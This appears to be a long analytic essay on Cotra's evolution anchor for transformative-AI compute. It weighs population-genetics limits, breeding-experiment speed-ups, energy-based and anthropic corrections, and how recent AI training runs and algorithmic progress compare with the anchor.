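Populations approach this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose that one individual in 100 has a new variant and a breeder makes it universal by breeding from that individual alone. This takes log₂100 = 6.6 bits of selection, and the population gains 6.6 bits. Weaker selection only raises the variant's chance of taking over, but the population can gain up to 100 bits for each bit of selection, because much less selection goes into making the variant spread quickly. Kimura's 1961 calculation treated each variant's rise as certain, so it covered only the case where each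 bit of selection gains one bit.

| Limit | Speed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane, 1957 | One replacement per 300 generations | Very large population, a separate cost for each gene, 10% of each generation lost |
| Kimura, 1961 | About 0.29 bits per generation | Haldane's kind of cost, at 0.199 per generation |
| MacKay, 2003, without sex | Up to about 1 bit per generation | Better half breeds, gene effects add up |
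| MacKay, 2003, with sex | Grows with the square root of the number of genes | The same, plus free recombination |
| Hledík and colleagues, 2022 | Up to 2*N* times the cost in bits | Any genes, but close to the limit only with weak selection on each |

Hledík and colleagues illustrate how loose their limit is with a population of 10,000 that has a selection cost of only 0.03 bits per generation. The limit would allow it to gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since selection was sometimes strong and may often have reversed direction.

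### How little a huge population adds

That example involves 10,000 individuals per generation for a million generations, or 10^10 in all. The anchor assumes a hundred billion times that total in animals alive at any one moment. Selection intensity gives another reason to doubt that a search would need so many, because the highest value in a sample from a bell curve rises slowly as the sample grows, roughly as √(2 ln *N*).

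| Number of individuals | Bits needed to pick out the best one | Expected height of the best (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10^6 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 10^9 | 30 | 6.1 |
| 10^12 | 40 | 7.1 |
| 10^21 | 70 | 9.6 |

The best of 10^21 individuals is only about three times as far above the mean as the best of 1,000. If selection intensity were all that mattered, a search with 1,000 individuals would need about three times as many generations but 10^18 times fewer individuals in each, reducing the total number of individuals by more than 17 orders of magnitude. If both searches instead keep the best fifth, the small one progresses just as fast per generation, because the intensity is 1.4 at either size.

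Natural selection didn't achieve the full 9.6 either. The 10^21 nematodes belong to many species spread over the whole planet, and most never compete with one another, so selection never picked the best from all 10^21.

### What large populations are good for

A population of 1,000 loses some good variants that a larger one would keep. *Evolution is sampling error* describes a simulation in which half of a population initially carries a variant that makes its carriers 10% fitter. Chance eliminates that variant about a quarter of the time in a population of ten, but almost never in a population of 100 or more. If the advantage is only 1%, even a population of 300 loses the variant about one time in twenty. Chance can also spread harmful variants. A typhoon in 1775 left about 20 survivors on the Pacific island of Pingelap, and almost a tenth of the islanders are now completely colour-blind,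 probably because one survivor carried the variant responsible.

Population size also limits how many genes selection can change at once. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, required selection on each gene to be strong enough to outweigh chance, and found that the number of genes must satisfy

$$n < -\frac{N_e}{2}\ln(1-L)$$

where *L* is the fraction of the population that selection removes in each generation. If it removes 10%, the limit is about 5% of the effective population size, or some 50 genes for a population of 1,000. If it removes half, the limit is about 350. Hledík and colleagues allow for more because they also count genes that selection nudges only slightly.

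Strict truncation also uses up diversity, which is why Robertson's limit on total gain grows with population size. In the crop-breeding simulations of *Evolutionary computing to assemble standing genetic diversity and achieve long‐term genetic gain*, truncation selection had used up all genetic diversity by generation 100 in every scenario. *Preservation of Genetic Variation in a Breeding Population for Long-Term Genetic Gain* explains part of this loss. A single overall score can hide a rare good variant in an otherwise mediocre plant, and the breeder discards both.

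Breeders can get more gain from the same diversity by planning which plants to cross. *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs* measured how efficiently simulated breeders turned diversity into gain. Under truncation selection, which picks only the highest-scoring plants, efficiency fell from 39.0 with one round of selection per year to 9.9 with six. It stayed around 40 when the breeders also planned their crosses to preserve diversity.

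All of these problems call for populations of hundreds or thousands, perhaps somewhat more, but nowhere near 10^21. Rare events are a more serious objection. Suppose that progress depends on a mutation that occurs in one birth in 10^9. It would appear about once in a million generations in a population of 1,000, and about a thousand times per generation in a population of 10^12. Either way, each occurrence takes about 10^9 births, so a smaller population doesn't reduce the number of births needed for this step. Directed selection does reduce it. A mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading in nature, so it has to arise about 50 times, whereas a breeder who recognises it needs it to arise only once.

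Rare gene combinations raise the same difficulty. Crow and Kimura (1965), in *Evolution in Sexual and Asexual Populations*, point out that sex could in principle produce an enormous number of gene combinations, but a generation cannot contain more combinations than individuals, and recombination breaks combinations up as readily as it makes them. With two variants of each gene, 1,000 individuals are enough to have about one of each combination of 10 genes, while 70 genes would take about 10^21 individuals. This limit hardly matters if each gene helps on its own. But if 40 genes had to change together before any of them helped, a population of 1,000 would need about a billion generations to try as many combinations as 10^12 individuals do in one.

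Still, a search needs numbers anywhere near evolution's only when it depends on an extremely rare event. Minnich and Hovde estimated that one cell in 10^14 would gain the ability to use citrate if neither of the mutations involved helped alone, and 10^14 births is a ten-millionth of the number of nematodes alive at any moment. Most of those nematodes also had no part in the steps that led to humans, which had to occur among our own ancestors and their relatives. If 100,000 hominins were alive at a time, only about 10^10 were born during the 3.19 million years of Gingerich's skull record, so any new mutation from that period that human intelligence needed arose within that many births. Earlier ancestors may have been far more numerous, so rarer steps could have occurred among them.

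This reasoning fails if Earth was one of the rare successes. One of the steps could then have been a one-in-10^20 accident, and a search with 10^10 births at that step would almost certainly miss it.

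## How large a discount on the evolution anchor does the evidence support?

Breeding experiments measure how fast a trait changes, while the evolution anchor counts computation. The cost of a search connects the two:

$$\text{cost} = N \times f \times g \times G$$

*N* is the number of animals, or candidate programs, alive at once. Each performs *f* FLOP per second, a generation lasts *g* seconds, and the search runs for *G* generations. Cotra estimates that *N* = 10^21 and *f* = 10^4, and her 10^16 seconds equal *gG*. If a typical generation lasted 10^6 seconds (about 12 days, which is reasonable for a tiny worm), there were 10^10 generations and 10^31 animals in total. That total is within the range of 10^30 to 10^40 that Eric Baum very roughly estimated for all the creatures that have ever lived.

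Faster selection reduces *G*, the number of generations, so a tenfold speed-up cuts the compute estimate by one order of magnitude. The measured ratio of directed to natural selection speed is about ten when natural selection pushes steadily in one direction, and larger when that direction changes. The discount from faster selection is also limited, because cutting *G* by 10 orders of magnitude would leave a single generation between a worm and a person.

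Larger discounts therefore have to come from the other factors. Smaller populations reduce *N* and shorter tests reduce *g*. Skipping traits unrelated to intelligence can reduce *f* if the programmer leaves out the parts of a nervous system that run a body. Otherwise it reduces *G*, because more of the selection acts on intelligence.

### Where evolution wasted effort

Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons why evolution was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Much of its selection acted on traits that have little to do with thinking, such as immune defenses against parasites. Cells also had to evolve the molecules that supply their energy, which a computer running on electricity does not need. The anchor already leaves out most of the evolution of those molecules, because it starts with the first neurons, which appeared long afterward. But parasites and immune systems kept evolving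 in response to each other throughout the period it covers.

Intelligence also had drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower growth, which the guppy and fruit fly experiments confirm. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Weak selection for intelligence slowed the spread of each improvement, and so delayed later improvements that built on it.

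Shulman and Bostrom also expected engineers to avoid some dead ends. Evolution can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer might notice the problem and search more widely, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. The maze experiments are a reason for caution, since the search that aimed at the exit got stuck far more often than the one that ignored it. An engineer who knows a good route can save a lot of computation, but one who guesses wrong may use more than evolution did.

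Evolution also keeps producing mutations that reliably kill. If nine in ten mutations were lethal, avoiding all of them would cut the number of candidates by one order of magnitude. The anchor would fall by less than that, because it counts computation by nervous systems, and an embryo that dies before it grows neurons adds nothing to the count.

Cotra names two more inefficiencies. First, population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, and she thought natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Second, selection is noisy, since an animal's number of offspring depends heavily on luck and on traits other than intelligence, while a programmer can test directly for the desired behaviour.

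The noise could account for a discount of one or two orders of magnitude, about as much as the breeding experiments suggest for speed. If intelligence explains 1% of the variation in how many offspring animals have, a correlation of 0.1, then a breeder who measured intelligence perfectly and culled just as strictly would get ten times the response that natural selection produces. If intelligence explains only 0.01%, she would get a hundred times the response.

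*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) responds to these inefficiencies by lowering the probability of the evolution anchor from Cotra's 10% to 3%. He argues that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary search because it calculates how to adjust every number in the network instead of trying random changes. Programmers can also build in human knowledge and skip large parts of what evolution had to discover. His best-guess version of the model moved the median date by which people could afford the computation from about 2052 to about 2036, but several other changes contributed, including faster algorithmic progress. Lowering the probability makes the anchor less likely to be the right guide, but it doesn't provide a discount because it doesn't estimate how much computation a better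 search would need.

Quintin Pope makes a related point about *N* in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that the best known way to get a capable system from a fixed amount of computation is to train one large model, and that splitting the computation among millions of much smaller models with slightly different designs is wasteful. A search that put its computation into one large model would hardly have a population at all.

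### Three worked cases

Neither these arguments nor the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected use measured rates of selection, so the three cases below come from an original calculation.

| | Evolution anchor | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at once (*N*) | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^8 | 10^4 |
| FLOP per second each (*f*) | 10^4 | 10^4 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Seconds per generation (*g*) | 10^6 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^7 |
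| Generations (*G*) | 10^10 | 10^9 | 10^4 | 10^3 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 10^40 | 10^36 | 10^29 |
| Discount | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The cautious case changes only the number of generations. It assumes that natural selection was already pushing nervous systems steadily towards intelligence and that a directed search would be ten times as fast. The factor of ten comes from breeding experiments, but those experiments don't show that the search could keep up that speed for a billion generations, since animal breeders have kept selection going for several hundred at most.

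The other two cases count only the last stage of the search, when the candidates have brains as large as a human's. If the population stays the same size throughout, large brains account for most of the computation. Both cases start from the estimate that 100,000 hominins alive at a time performed about 10^34 FLOP over 3.19 million years.

In the middle case, selection is again ten times as fast, so the roughly 130,000 generations of hominin evolution shrink to about 10,000. Each candidate still lives for a natural generation of about 30 years. The population is 1,000 times as large as the hominins', because the search keeps 1,000 separate lines going. Keeping only one line would assume that the programmer knew in advance which lineage on Earth would succeed. The number 1,000 is a guess, and changing it by a factor of ten changes the discount by the same factor.

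Earlier stages add to the total compute. If a monkey-sized brain performs 10^14 FLOP per second, simulating 30 million years of ancestors with such brains, also sped up tenfold, would take about another 10^36 FLOP. Ancestors with much smaller brains would take far less. A worm's whole life takes about 10^10 FLOP, so 1% of the middle case's compute would cover 10^24 worms. The programmer could therefore wait for very rare mutations early in the search, but not late in it.

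The generous case assumes that natural selection on hominin brains often changed direction, which makes a directed search 100 times as fast. That still allows ten times as many generations as the guppy experiments suggest the growth in brain volume alone would need. The case also assumes a single line of 10,000 candidates, following the argument that directed selection rarely needs enormous populations, and cuts each test from 30 years to four months. The resulting 10^29 FLOP is below every other anchor in Cotra's report except the human lifetime, so the evolution anchor would no longer be an upper bound.

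The length of the test is probably the least certain number in the table. Shulman and Bostrom thought a programmer could plausibly test a candidate with far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a natural lifespan. But four months of experience are not enough to tell which of two babies will be the better engineer. For her neural-network anchors, Cotra called the length of experience needed for each test her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude.

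The FLOP per second of a human brain is also very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the estimates in the report Cotra relied on run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21. At the top of that range, the middle case would take 7 × 10^42 FLOP, more than the anchor. But the discount would change less than the FLOP total, because Cotra's figure for worms would probably rise along with the one for humans.

### Savings that overlap

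Adding up the discounts from every separate argument gives an absurd result. Suppose someone took 17 orders of magnitude off the anchor for a smaller population, 2 for faster selection, 2 for less noise and 1 for skipping lethal mutations. The remaining 10^19 FLOP would equal less than three hours of one human brain's computation.

Most of the error comes from the population. The saving of 17 orders of magnitude applies to a population of worms, but the search has to end with something far larger than a worm. In the middle case, the smaller population saves 13 orders of magnitude, but larger brains add back 11 and longer lives add back 3, which more than cancels the saving. The net saving therefore comes from the number of generations, which falls by 6 orders of magnitude. Only one of those 6 is due to faster selection, because the hominin stage was already short.

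The discounts for speed, noise and wasted selection also overlap. A breeder changes a trait faster than nature does largely because she selects on that trait alone and keeps luck out of her choices. The tenfold ratio in the breeding data therefore already includes at least part of what evolution wasted on immune systems and lost to chance. A forecast that uses this ratio should not discount again for wasted selection unless there is evidence that the waste was greater for intelligence than for the traits in the experiments. Guppy brains provide no such evidence, because they responded to breeding about as readily as body weight does.

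Algorithmic progress can lead to the same mistake. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that Cotra's model already lets better algorithms reduce the evolution anchor to as little as 0.001% of its 2020 value, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress includes better ways to search, so a forecaster who starts from the middle case's 10^36 FLOP and then applies the full reduction for future algorithms may count the same improvement twice and estimate 10^31 FLOP for a search that needs 10^36.

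### The cost of a world to live in

Some corrections would raise the anchor instead of lowering it. Rerunning evolution would require computing animals' surroundings as well as their brains, because neurons respond to what an animal senses. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose training had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. He thought that leaving the surroundings out of the anchor could matter by many orders of magnitude, but he did not know how many. His example of a simple environment was the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and his example of a complicated one was a simulation of the whole Earth in as much detail as weather models give the atmosphere.

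Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that simulating a single world for the whole of evolution, at the level of detail of a video game or a weather model, would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Neither kind of simulation includes the grains of soil that a nematode lives among.

The compute required depends on how finely the simulation divides the Earth, whose surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres. Giving every 10-by-10-metre plot its own copy of Minecraft would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP per second, a quarter of what the anchor's worms use. Giving every worm its own copy would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP per second, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP in total, almost 8 orders of magnitude above the anchor.

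In a search with fewer and larger brains, the compute needed to simulate an environment mostly stops being a problem. Each candidate in the middle case uses 10^15 FLOP per second, so a private copy of Minecraft would add 0.05% to its compute. Cotra argued that text, code and some mathematical problems take very little compute to present to a model. She also noted that game-playing programs used roughly as much computation as the games they played, and she expected models to grow faster than their environments. Shulman and Bostrom similarly thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. The compute needed for the environment is therefore a serious objection to a literal rerun of evolution but a weak one to a directed search, unless intelligence requires a very detailed world.

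Jennifer Lin's *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022) raises another objection, which is harder to quantify. Rerunning evolution requires a set of possible brain designs to search, and nobody knows how to specify one that contains a design capable of general intelligence and is practical to search. Brains have more complicated wiring than the artificial networks of 2020, and they change their own structure during life. Lin suggested measuring the size of the set and estimating how much computation various methods would need to search it, but she gave no figure.

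This objection also affects how far results from breeding carry over. A breeder's animals already have genomes in which many small random changes produce a slightly different animal that still works. Shulman and Bostrom mention Baum's view that the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable aid to search, and that it developed before the first neurons. The anchor leaves out the search needed to find it. If a programmer represents her candidates poorly, nearly all random changes may break them, and selection would then be slower than in any of the breeding experiments.

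### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil's figure of 10^45 FLOP comes from the Earth's energy supply, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 10^47 erasures a year. He then made four reductions:

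- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 because real systems don't reach the limit
- 2 to 3 because evolution used only a little of the Earth's energy
- 2 because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

About 10^36 FLOP a year remain, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt found this a more reliable upper bound than Cotra's, since it should include all neural activity and much else. They replaced the Landauer limit with the energy a human body or brain uses per FLOP. A body probably does more computation per joule than is done with the average joule of sunlight, much of which is reflected back into space, so the result should still be an upper bound.

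| Energy per FLOP based on | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Landauer limit | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| The human body | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |
| The human brain | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |

The best guesses for the body and brain methods are 3 to 4 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. The upper bound that Ahuja and Schmidt emphasise, 2 × 10^40, is also below her estimate but much closer to it.

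These figures depend on both efficiency and the share of the Earth's energy that powered anything that computes. A human body uses about 100 watts, and its brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second by Cotra's estimate, which makes 10^-13 joules per FLOP. Dividing a billion years of the Earth's full energy supply by that number gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^40 also requires assuming that only about one joule in two million powered anything that computes. That share could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

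The energy method re-estimates how much computation evolution did, whereas the breeding data bear on the discount, which is what a better search saves. If evolution used only 2 × 10^37 FLOP, a search ten times as fast would need 2 × 10^36, close to the middle case. The middle case would not change, because it is based on brains and generations and does not use the 10^41 figure.

### How lucky was the Earth?

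The anchor could also be too low because Earth may have been lucky. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how hard it was to evolve, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil tried to estimate how much this matters. He used economist Robin Hanson's model, in which intelligent life has to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable.

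If there are *n* hard steps in a row, the chance of getting through all of them in a time *T* grows in proportion to *T*^*n*. Hanson's model suggested to Erdil that about one planet in 10^20 produces an expanding civilisation within ten billion years. For success to become likely, *T* has to rise by a factor of about 10^(20/*n*), and at a constant population the computation rises with it:

$$\text{orders of magnitude to add} \approx \frac{20}{n}$$

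The correction would add 2 orders of magnitude if there were ten hard steps, the number Erdil took from Hanson's model. It would add 4 with five steps, almost 7 with three, and 20 with only one. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as 3 to 12 steps and report the correction as up to 6 orders of magnitude.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the number of hard steps, and the timing of evolution provides some evidence about that number. Shulman and Bostrom repeat Hanson's comparison with someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, in a world where people hear only about successes. In a successful attempt, even a lock that would take a million years on average must have opened within the hour. The hard locks therefore all seem to take about the same time, and the time left over at the end is about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next.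 The Earth will probably remain habitable for about 1.1 billion more years out of a total of some 5.5 billion, so the gaps between hard steps should be about a billion years, which suggests four or five steps. Fewer steps imply a larger correction, so evidence against a long series of hard steps doesn't make Earth look less lucky. With four or five steps, Erdil's formula adds 4 to 5 orders of magnitude.

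The correction applies to the anchor only if at least one hard step came after the first neurons, because the anchor doesn't cover any luck before then. The 600 million years since the first neurons appeared are shorter than the typical gap between hard steps, so they may well include no hard step.

Evidence from other animals points the same way. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed good memories and tool use separately from us. Evolution therefore produced fairly clever animals from simple nervous systems more than once, which would be very unlikely if this required a hard step. The most recent part of human evolution probably didn't contain a hard step either. If the few million years between apes and humans were a typical gap between hard steps, there would have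 to have been something like 100 of them in Earth's history, which Erdil thought inconsistent with how long other transitions took.

Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, in an ancestor that all these clever animals share, so an unlikely feature of early neurons could have helped every one of them. Today's artificial neurons may lack that feature. The brains of crows and octopuses might also work in a way that doesn't scale up to human ability. Some critics reject hard steps altogether, arguing that intelligence appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life.

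Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The evidence from octopuses and from timing then matters as described above. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves fairly easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Some philosophers see this as a reason to reject the assumption. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that neither approach defeats the argument that people could repeat what evolution did, although the Self-Sampling Assumption leaves much more doubt.

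A directed search might offset part of the correction for evolution's luck. If the hard step was a mutation with a 1% advantage, a breeder who recognised it would need about a fiftieth as many occurrences as nature did, a reduction of 1.7 orders of magnitude. That would nearly cancel the correction for ten hard steps but not the one for four or five. If the mutation had no visible benefit until other mutations were present, the breeder could not recognise it and there would be no reduction.

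### What breeding data can settle

Breeding experiments give better evidence on the number of generations than on the other three factors in the compute formula. They show that directed selection on an existing trait is about ten times as fast as steady natural selection, which lowers the anchor from 10^41 to about 10^40 FLOP. A discount of 2 or 3 orders of magnitude is reasonable if you think selection on nervous systems often changed direction. However, the fossil record of body size is weak support for that view, and soft tissue like a worm's nervous system rarely fossilises.

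Breeding experiments also support part of the argument for smaller populations. Robertson's theory predicted fairly well how far lines of different sizes would respond over 50 generations, which supports the claim that a few hundred or thousand parents are enough for traits that depend on many genes of small effect. The experiments provide much less evidence about how many candidates a search needs when it has to wait for something new to arise. The 1,000 separate lines in the middle case have no experimental basis.

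Breeding can't show how short a test of intelligence could be. Dairy breeders can judge young cows by their DNA, before they give milk, only because they have records of DNA and milk yield from a great many earlier cows. A programmer would need similar records of which early signs predict later intelligence. Breeding also can't show how much computation a simulated environment would need, because breeders don't have to simulate the physical world.

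The same is true of luck, because every animal in a breeding experiment descends from ancestors that had already passed whatever hard steps there were. Guppies or mice would respond to selection at the same rate on a very lucky planet as on an ordinary one. If the true correction for luck is 4 or 5 orders of magnitude, it would cancel most or all of the discount in the middle case and leave the cautious case 3 or 4 orders of magnitude above Cotra's original figure.

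## What do real AI training runs show?

Nobody has bred AI systems on nearly the scale of the worked cases, but companies have used huge amounts of computation to train them by other methods. Their best models are very capable and took far less than 10^41 FLOP. Most of that difference has causes other than directed search, so it doesn't measure how much computation a directed search saves.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

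The largest training run of known size, according to Epoch AI, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the newest runs are probably larger. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure, based on Epoch AI's estimates, of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 50 million times what GPT-1 took in 2018. The evolution anchor is still 14 orders of magnitude above the GPT-6 Astra figure.

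Companies rarely publish how much compute their training runs took. In Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models*, the least certain estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, which would change the gap by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Some leading models also took less compute than outsiders assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the largest models could have taken more, since McCandlish said only "most".

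Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the evaluation group METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks can measure. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, a record according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). No model has yet met Cotra's definition of transformative AI, so the amount of computation needed to reach it is still unknown.

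Comparing one training run with the whole of evolution is also slightly unfair, because the anchor counts every failed lineage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that published figures cover only the final run and leave out the experiments before it. The same article projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computation for research and development in 2025. If a chip that performs 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice rents for $2 an hour, $9 billion buys about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's final run. Ten companies spending that much for five years would reach about 2 × 10^29. Counting the experiments narrows the gap, but only to about 12 orders of magnitude.

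### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Cotra's model tracked effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared that with growth of about 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. Raw computation contributed a factor of 3.6, which matches her total only by coincidence, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, where she had assumed 1.3.

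If she expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms, she expected raw computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Her forecast was then only slightly low on hardware and spending, and most of the error came from algorithms. A threefold error each year compounds to a factor of more than 200 in five years.

Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. A threefold gain each year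 halves the computation needed roughly every eight months. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Faster algorithmic progress also changes the comparison with Cotra's anchors, which are stated in terms of 2020 algorithms. Threefold gains each year for six years multiply to about 700, so GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP would be equivalent to roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 70 times her lifetime anchor of 10^28 and about a fourteenth of her short-horizon neural network anchor, but still 11 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor.

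Alexander's post gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10^41. The higher number matches Erdil's estimate from sunlight. The mistake doesn't affect Alexander's argument, because he thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and that dropping them would barely move Cotra's central date. But anyone who takes the anchor from his post will start 4 orders of magnitude too high, an error nearly as large as the middle case's entire discount.

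### Was the method sound?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach mostly worked and that one bad input made the answer wrong. One critic replied in a forum post that the method itself was wrong. Multiplying several rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give a result within a factor of five. But multiplying or averaging can't fix a guess that has nothing to do with the quantity being estimated. The critic's main example was the evolution anchor. He argued that the computation of individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that readers should have been suspicious of the other numbers the same process produced.

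That objection is stronger against the 10% weight Cotra gave the anchor than against its use as an upper bound. An upper bound can include irrelevant computation and still be valid, as long as it includes everything that was needed. But including irrelevant computation makes it a poor central estimate, and averaging it with the other anchors treats it as a central estimate.

The critic also thought progress had sped up because of a new way of improving models, the kind of surprise that Yudkowsky had said would make Cotra's calculations obsolete. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Since 2024, models have also used much more computation to reason before they reply. Alexander acknowledges this change but considers it too small to matter over many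 orders of magnitude.

Recent figures suggest that reinforcement learning has added a fair amount to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The later rise from 149 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 is about as large.

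Pretraining progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's measurements of how badly its pretrained models predict a fixed set of data from its own code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A forecast that extended the earlier trend for either kind of training would have missed part of what happened, which supports the critic. But effective compute was still a useful summary of progress, and Cotra's forecast would have been much better with a better estimate of its growth.

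### Why the gap is weak evidence about selection

The models took 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor, but pretraining uses gradient descent rather than selection among random variants. The gradient shows how to adjust every weight in the network at once, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the network three times.

A rough calculation shows how much that is worth. Suppose that a network has *P* adjustable numbers, and that a training step moves them all by a small total distance. Moving along the gradient gives the largest possible improvement. A random move of the same length lines up with the gradient only by chance, and its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √*P*. Selection can improve on this by trying *N* random moves and keeping the best, which lies *z* standard deviations above the average. The gradient step is then better by

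$$\frac{\sqrt{P}}{z}$$

With a trillion adjustable numbers and 1,000 tries, *z* is 3.2 and the ratio is about 300,000. Selection also needs 1,000 tests while the gradient needs three, so the gradient gives about 10^8 times as much improvement per operation. Recombining the best candidates would reduce this advantage, as would searching over something like a genome, which has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain has connections. But the calculation doesn't include how a breeder chooses parents, and the advantage it gives is larger than any measured speed-up from breeding.

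Language models also learn from text that people wrote. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the writers produced one token per second, the text took them 1.5 × 10^13 seconds, during which their brains performed about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. Training Llama 3 took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, several hundred times less. The figure for the writers leaves out the years they spent learning and everything their ancestors discovered. A model can learn arithmetic from textbooks instead of rediscovering it, an advantage evolution did not have.

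Finally, engineers choose which changes to try. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how AI companies use much of their computation for experiments comparing training recipes, so that a long, expensive run uses a recipe that already works at a smaller scale. Breeders do something similar when they judge a young bull by its DNA, but they cannot design the DNA.

With so many other savings, the gap would be about as wide whether directed selection were ten times faster than natural selection or no faster at all, so the gap can't help anyone choose between a discount of 1 and a discount of 5.

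### Pope's objection to the comparison

Pope goes further and argues that evolution and AI training differ too much for forecasters to learn about one from the other. In Pope's account, each animal learns during its life, and natural selection slightly changes the genes that set up the next animal's learning. If a human brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. That learning disappears when the person dies, and the species keeps only a small shift in its genes.

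Human culture reduced this waste by passing knowledge between generations. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in culture, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. He expects no similar jump in AI because developers put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the result, so they never had the same waste to eliminate.

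Developers do start each new model mostly from scratch, which looks like the same waste. Pope replies that reusing the old work would save little, because each generation of models uses so much more computation than the last. At Epoch AI's rate, with each yearly run five times as large as the one before, all the earlier runs together add up to a quarter of the newest one (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). He also points to experiments with two-level training. One method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on learning within each task as on the outer search, and later researchers removed nearly all of that learning with little loss of performance.

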